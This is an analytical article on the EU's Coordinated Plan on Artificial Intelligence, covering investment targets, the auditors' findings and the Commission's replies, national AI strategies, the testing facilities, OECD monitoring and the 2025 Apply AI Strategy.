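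In its April 2018 calculations, the Commission assumed that EU grants would attract private money. According to the auditors, it did not significantly increase private co-financing, and the rate in AI projects was similar to that in other Horizon 2020 projects. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) said that most of the projects were of types that the EU funds in full, because the technology was not yet mature. It added that companies usually have to pay at least half under the Digital Europe Programme, and that indirect investment by industry is much larger than direct co-financing. Full EU funding explains the low rate but also undermines the 2018 assumption, because companies have no need to contribute to projects funded this way. The Commission also conceded that it could not fully track co-financing through its funding programmes.

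The Commission came close to its goal of spending €1.5 billion on AI in 2018–2020. In the next two years it missed its goal of €2 billion by €600 million, as Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* reports. The auditors attributed this to the late adoption of Horizon Europe, the main source of EU money for AI projects. The programme was due to start in January 2021, but the Commission did not publish its main work programme until June.

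The Commission replied that it had mobilised more than €3 billion in 2021–2022, over twice the €1.4 billion that the auditors' shortfall implies. Its figure covers money offered in calls for proposals under Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, not money paid out. The Commission also relied on a new labelling system that records the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe, including projects in which AI may be only one of several tools. It did not reconcile the two figures, so its reply gives reason to doubt the exact size of the shortfall but does not show that there was none.

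The auditors also found that the EU had provided only modest capital to AI companies. The Commission objected that they had looked at share purchases by the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for risky new technology, but ignored its grants. The Commission counted €105 million in grants and equity for 2019–2020, and €440 million in grants and proposed equity for 2021–2023. These add up to €545 million, close to the €550 million that the same reply elsewhere calls "equity support", so the Commission did not keep grants and equity apart.

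The Commission accepted the recommendation to reassess the investment target by mid-2025, and acknowledged that the 2018 figure "can no longer serve as a benchmark" after the surge of investment in generative AI. National governments used the same words in a draft response to the audit, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council wants more investment in AI*. The Commission rejected separate targets for each country, arguing that they would fragment investment and lead governments to duplicate work in popular fields. The OECD was still using the 2018 target as its benchmark in October 2025.

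### InvestAI and the difficulty of tracing the money

By then the Commission was announcing much larger sums. A package for AI start-ups, announced in January 2024, was meant to generate close to €4 billion by 2027. The Commission expected to attract about a quarter of this from private investors with €100 million of its own money. In February 2025 Commission President von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories.

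InvestAI is ten times as large as the target for 2018–2020, but smaller than the €257 billion estimated for 2023 alone using the OECD's method. However, InvestAI is a pledge of future public and private money, whereas the OECD total consists largely of salaries and software that companies were already paying for. Fonteneau and colleagues warn that announcements about AI often mix actual spending with soft commitments, budget allocations and multi-year political plans.

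Even the EU's own contribution is hard to trace. The auditors recommended that the Commission label AI spending across the whole EU budget, as it had begun to do in Horizon Europe. The Commission refused, because the EU institutions had agreed to track only climate, biodiversity and gender equality in this way, and further labels would burden recipients. Outside researchers have tried to trace the spending, including the think tank Open Future in 2026. Fonteneau and colleagues describe an earlier attempt, in 2023, by the consultancy Eticas, which collected data from various EU funding sources and arrived at €10 billion for AI projects between 2014 and 2020. The Commission's figures for Horizon 2020 over the same period add up to about €2.6 billion.

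## Coordination and the national AI strategies

The Commission's investment target depended on national budgets that it did not control, so it used the Coordinated Plan to try to get governments to invest more and to align their investments.

### How the plan was meant to work

The plan was to be "rolling". In the December 2018 annex, the European Commission called it a first edition, which the Commission and the member states would monitor and review every year.

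A group of national officials, the Member States' Group on Digitising European Industry and Artificial Intelligence, would steer the discussions, meet at least twice a year and ensure coordination across national ministries, industry, academia and civil society. In 2019 the Commission and the governments would choose common benchmarks for investment and for the use of AI. By mid-2019 every government would have a national AI strategy that stated how much it would invest and how it would carry out its measures. The strategy could take any form, including a section on AI in a strategy on another subject.

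The strategies would supply national figures, and the benchmarks would make them comparable. The group could then see where countries were duplicating work or leaving gaps, and the next yearly edition could address these problems. The annex does not spell out this sequence, but the group would have had little to coordinate without comparable figures.

The Commission mostly wrote that it "will" act and that member states "are encouraged" to. For example, it planned to give networks of AI research centres €50 million in 2020, and encouraged governments to bring their industries into these networks. There were exceptions, as member states "will map" their research centres and the Commission only "envisages" some of its own spending. The European Court of Auditors counted 43 measures for the Commission and 17 for member states, and found the Commission's more detailed. The Commission could carry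 out most of its measures through programmes it managed, while the member states' measures depended on separate decisions by 28 governments.

### The national strategies

In December 2018, the European Commission listed five member states with a dedicated AI strategy: France, Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Germany. Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Ireland had included AI in a broader digital strategy, and eleven more countries were drafting one. The remaining eight were Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece, Hungary, Lithuania, Malta and Romania.

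Only ten of the 28 members had published a strategy by June 2019, according to the European Court of Auditors. The most recent were Czechia, Denmark, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Portugal. By mid-2023 the number had risen to 23 of the 27 remaining members. Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania had not yet published one. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 24 of the 27 had a strategy in December 2024 and the other three were working on theirs.

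The auditors' count of national strategies for 2019 is stricter than the plan, which also accepted AI measures within other strategies. The Netherlands and Ireland could have argued that they already met the requirement when the Commission set the deadline. Because the requirement was so loose, the number of strategies is a poor measure of what governments were doing.

France and Germany announced the most public money. France presented its strategy in March 2018, before the Declaration of Cooperation, with more than €1.5 billion for 2018–2022, or about €300 million a year. The strategy drew on a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, who had recommended concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence. Germany followed in November 2018 with €3 billion for 2019–2025, or about €430 million a year. It put more weight on new professorships, promising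 at least 100, and on getting AI into small and medium-sized companies.

Germany added €2 billion in 2020, and France allotted another €1.5 billion for 2022–2025. This brought their combined funding to an average of roughly €1.1 billion a year, a little over 5% of the EU's annual target of €20 billion. Even if every other government had matched them in proportion to its size, companies would have had to provide most of the money.

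### The 2021 review

The second edition of the Coordinated Plan came in April 2021, 28 months after the first, as the annex to the European Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It aims to accelerate investment in AI, carry out the existing strategies fully and on time, and align policies so that national and EU measures do not diverge.

The Commission grouped the actions under four pillars. In 2022 it internally reviewed its progress on the actions it was responsible for, and the European Court of Auditors published the results for the 38 actions due in 2021 or 2022.

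| Pillar | Main subjects | Actions due | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling conditions | Exchange of policy knowledge, data, computing capacity | 8 | 4 |
| Excellence "from the lab to the market" | Research centres, partnership with industry, testing facilities, capital for companies | 5 | 3 |
| AI that works for people | Skills, rules that create trust, promotion of the EU's approach abroad | 9 | 2 |
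| Leadership in seven sectors | Climate and environment; health; robotics; the public sector; law enforcement, migration and asylum; mobility; agriculture | 16 | 11 |

The sector pillar was the main addition to the 2018 plan, and the Commission was late with more than two-thirds of the pillar's actions. Funding also did not closely match the pillar's list of sectors. Under Horizon Europe, only health, robotics and smart mobility each received at least 10% of AI grants.

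In the 2021 review, the European Commission set clearer deadlines than in 2018. It also strengthened the actions on health and the environment in response to the pandemic and the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. It pointed governments to the new Recovery and Resilience Facility, a fund of €672.5 billion in loans and grants for recovery from the pandemic. Governments had to spend at least 20% of the money on digital measures, which could amount to €134 billion, but none of this was reserved for AI. The Commission described the contents of the plan's four pillars as "suggestions". It proposed the AI Act alongside the plan, but the Act's binding rules would not cover national investment.

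### One joint action: the testing facilities

The testing and experimentation facilities, one of the joint actions, are sites where companies can try out fairly mature AI under real or nearly real conditions, such as on an experimental farm or in a "smart hospital". A start-up with a weeding robot could test it in a field before selling it to farmers. Since few small companies can afford such a site, the Commission wanted a limited number of large ones, open to users from all over Europe.

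In 2018 the European Commission envisaged spending about €1.5 billion from the Digital Europe Programme on new AI test sites after 2020. It would encourage member states to match this, for a total of €3 billion. Member states would first list their existing test sites, then choose the new ones with the Commission in 2019.

By the time of the audit, the Commission had committed €110.8 million, about 7% of the EU's share, to four facilities covering agriculture and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and smart cities. The European Court of Auditors attributed the slow start partly to the late adoption of the Digital Europe Programme. The Commission had not yet invited bids for facilities in finance, transport, earth monitoring or security, although the programme's regulation names these fields.

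The 7% needs qualification, because the programme runs until 2027 and the 2018 figure was proposed before the EU had adopted the budget. But the AI part of the final budget is €2.1 billion, which also pays for data spaces and a shared library of AI tools. Spending €1.5 billion on test sites would take more than 70% of it. In the first two years, the Commission budgeted about four times as much for data spaces as for test sites.

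The four facilities started in 2023 and took more than a year to set up. The manufacturing facility, a five-year project, was to be fully operational for only three years. The auditors also found that the facilities had no common catalogue of services, so companies in countries without a site might never hear of them. The American plan for a national AI research resource, by contrast, provided for a single portal.

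In its reply, the European Commission wrote that the AI infrastructure it had set up since 2021 was "fully operational as of March 2024". That date is compatible with the auditors' account, since it is more than a year after the start of 2023. But two pages later, the Commission described the facilities and other infrastructure as "currently in different phases of implementation", with benefits to come over months and years. It did not address the gap between €110.8 million and €1.5 billion. It accepted the recommendation to create a single access point by mid-2026 and proposed the European Digital Innovation Hubs for this role, since more than 90% of them declared expertise in AI.

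The hubs were also late. Most of the first 136 began work in January 2023, and 15 more were not yet operating at the end of June. A programme to help public administrations buy AI, due in 2021, had not begun by the time of the audit, and the Commission had ordered a study instead.

### Why coordination had "limited effects"

The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that the Commission's coordination with member states had only "limited effects" because the Commission lacked the necessary tools and information. Almost every part of the mechanism planned in 2018 had worked only partly or not at all.

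The member states' group was the only coordinating body. According to the European Court of Auditors, it had no terms of reference and no broad high-level mandate, and the Council did not follow up its work. The Commission consulted it mainly when preparing the plans and its own later measures. Between 2018 and 2022 the group did not discuss the research agenda, apart from some infrastructure projects, although research received the largest share of public support for AI. Nor did it cooperate with another expert group that was working on digital research for Horizon Europe. In the United States, a standing committee set up in 2018 coordinated the AI research of federal agencies.

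The Commission never set up the regularly updated benchmarks it had planned. Its researchers at AI Watch published three comparisons of national strategies between 2020 and 2022, but neither AI Watch nor the Commission drew recommendations from them, and the Commission then ended the series. The annual reviews did not take place. The only internal report, from 2022, covered some of the Commission's own actions and none of its recommendations to governments, so nobody was checking whether member states did what the plan "encouraged" them to do.

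As a result, the Commission could not say how much each country would contribute to the investment target. Only nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had a multi-year target for public spending on AI. The auditors noted that the EU has a framework for aligning national plans with its climate targets, and that the voluntary method used for AI did not rule out a similar one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the climate framework rests on a binding regulation, but the Commission needed no new law to hold a yearly review or give the group terms of reference.

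The European Commission defended the 2018 plan, writing that it was "evident" that the plan had succeeded "by achieving the adoption of 23 national AI strategies", even if some were late. It said it had developed the plan with the member states and taken the needs of each into account. It also listed improvements: a new expert group on AI in 2022, a monitoring framework that it had begun to develop in 2023 and would run with the OECD, and the AI Office, a Commission department established in February 2024. These remedies are sensible, but most of them address faults that the auditors had found, and they came too late to affect the earlier years.

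National ministers responded on 5 November 2024, in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). They took note of the "limited effects" without saying whether they agreed. They called for a revision of the 2021 plan to reflect newer technology and law, but sided with the Commission against prescriptive national investment targets. They also wanted a wider exchange of information through the AI Office and the AI Board, where national representatives meet under the AI Act. They addressed nearly all their requests to the Commission. They set no deadline for their own governments and promised no money, though governments were supposed to carry out much of the plan.

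### What governments told the OECD

The new monitoring produced a fuller picture of national policy than the auditors had. For its study of the plan, published in 2025, the OECD surveyed all 27 governments between July and October 2024 and interviewed officials from 23 of them. It then wrote a note on each country, which the national authorities validated. The study was a joint project with the Commission, and much of it relies on what governments reported about themselves, so it is better evidence of which measures exist than of whether they work.

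Only 12 governments had a dedicated budget for their AI strategy. The others paid for AI through individual ministries or general digital programmes, which makes their spending harder to compare. More than half said they had evaluated their strategies, but few had published the results.

Most governments had considered the Coordinated Plan when writing their strategies, and many found its overall goals valuable but wanted more practical guidance on reaching them. The OECD concluded that domestic agendas largely determined the content of national policies and found limited evidence of structured work across borders. The exceptions were cloud computing, high-performance computing and some health projects, such as 1+Million Genomes, which aims to give researchers access to genetic data from many countries. Each country has an obvious advantage in sharing in these fields, because supercomputers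 are expensive and genetic studies need very large samples.

National priorities nevertheless resembled those of the 2021 review, with a strong focus on health, the public sector and mobility. The OECD called them generally consistent with the plan, whereas the Commission's researchers had found a partial mismatch in 2022. Consistent priorities are weak evidence of coordination, however, because countries can choose the same sector and still work separately. Seventeen countries reported a total of 49 AI initiatives in mobility, but only three had a dedicated initiative for sharing mobility data.

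### What the plan caused

The Commission credited the 2018 plan with the spread of national strategies. The auditors partly agreed, writing that the plans had helped to prompt strategies and updates, with some delay. The dates suggest a smaller effect. According to the Commission's list from December 2018, five countries had strategies before the plan appeared, and another fifteen had included AI in a digital strategy or were drafting an AI strategy. The plan could therefore have started the process from nothing in only eight countries. By mid-2023, four of these (Cyprus, Hungary, Lithuania and Malta) had a strategy, and the other four were the only member states without one.

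This reasoning may underrate the EU's influence, because the Commission had already encouraged national strategies in April 2018 and discussed the plan with governments from June. Some of the governments drafting a strategy in December may have started because of this. A common deadline can also help a ministry win its own government's approval for a strategy, even if the ministry misses the date.

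But governments had strong reasons of their own to adopt AI strategies. The United States published an AI research plan in 2016 and China a development plan in 2017, and France acted before there was any European text to follow. According to the OECD, the rise of generative AI later made the subject a higher priority for governments and prompted many updates. Neither the auditors nor the OECD compared EU members with similar countries outside the plan, which would be a fair test of its effect. On the available evidence, the plan probably led some governments to produce strategies sooner and gave those strategies a common vocabulary, but did little to change what governments spent or whom they worked with.

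The Coordinated Plan coordinated governments best when the Commission had money to offer. The four testing facilities and the network of hubs received EU grants, and governments probably would not have built the same cross-border network without that money.

### The plan and the Apply AI Strategy

On 8 October 2025 the European Commission sent the Parliament and the Council a new communication, the *Apply AI Strategy* (2025). It focuses more on using AI than on developing it, and aims to speed up adoption in key industries and the public sector. In a factsheet, the Commission describes an "AI First Policy", which encourages companies to adopt AI while considering the risks.

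The number of priority sectors has risen from seven in 2021 to eleven. Six of the seven remain much the same, while "defence, security and space" has replaced law enforcement, migration and asylum. The four new sectors are manufacturing and construction, energy, electronic communications, and culture and media.

The Apply AI Strategy also creates a single governance mechanism through which sectoral stakeholders can take part in AI policymaking, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Apply AI Strategy to accelerate sectoral AI adoption* (2025). The Coordinated Plan, by contrast, gave its group of national officials the task of aligning government policies.

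It is unclear whether the Coordinated Plan still runs alongside the new strategy. In 2018 the Commission expected that it might last until 2027, and because it is a policy paper, it can end without a formal repeal. The Council treated the two as separate in November 2024, when it asked for a revision of the plan and welcomed the coming Apply AI Strategy in the same paragraph. The OECD was still presenting its findings on the plan to national officials in June 2025. The plan may therefore formally remain in place, but the yearly reviews meant to keep it up to date never began.
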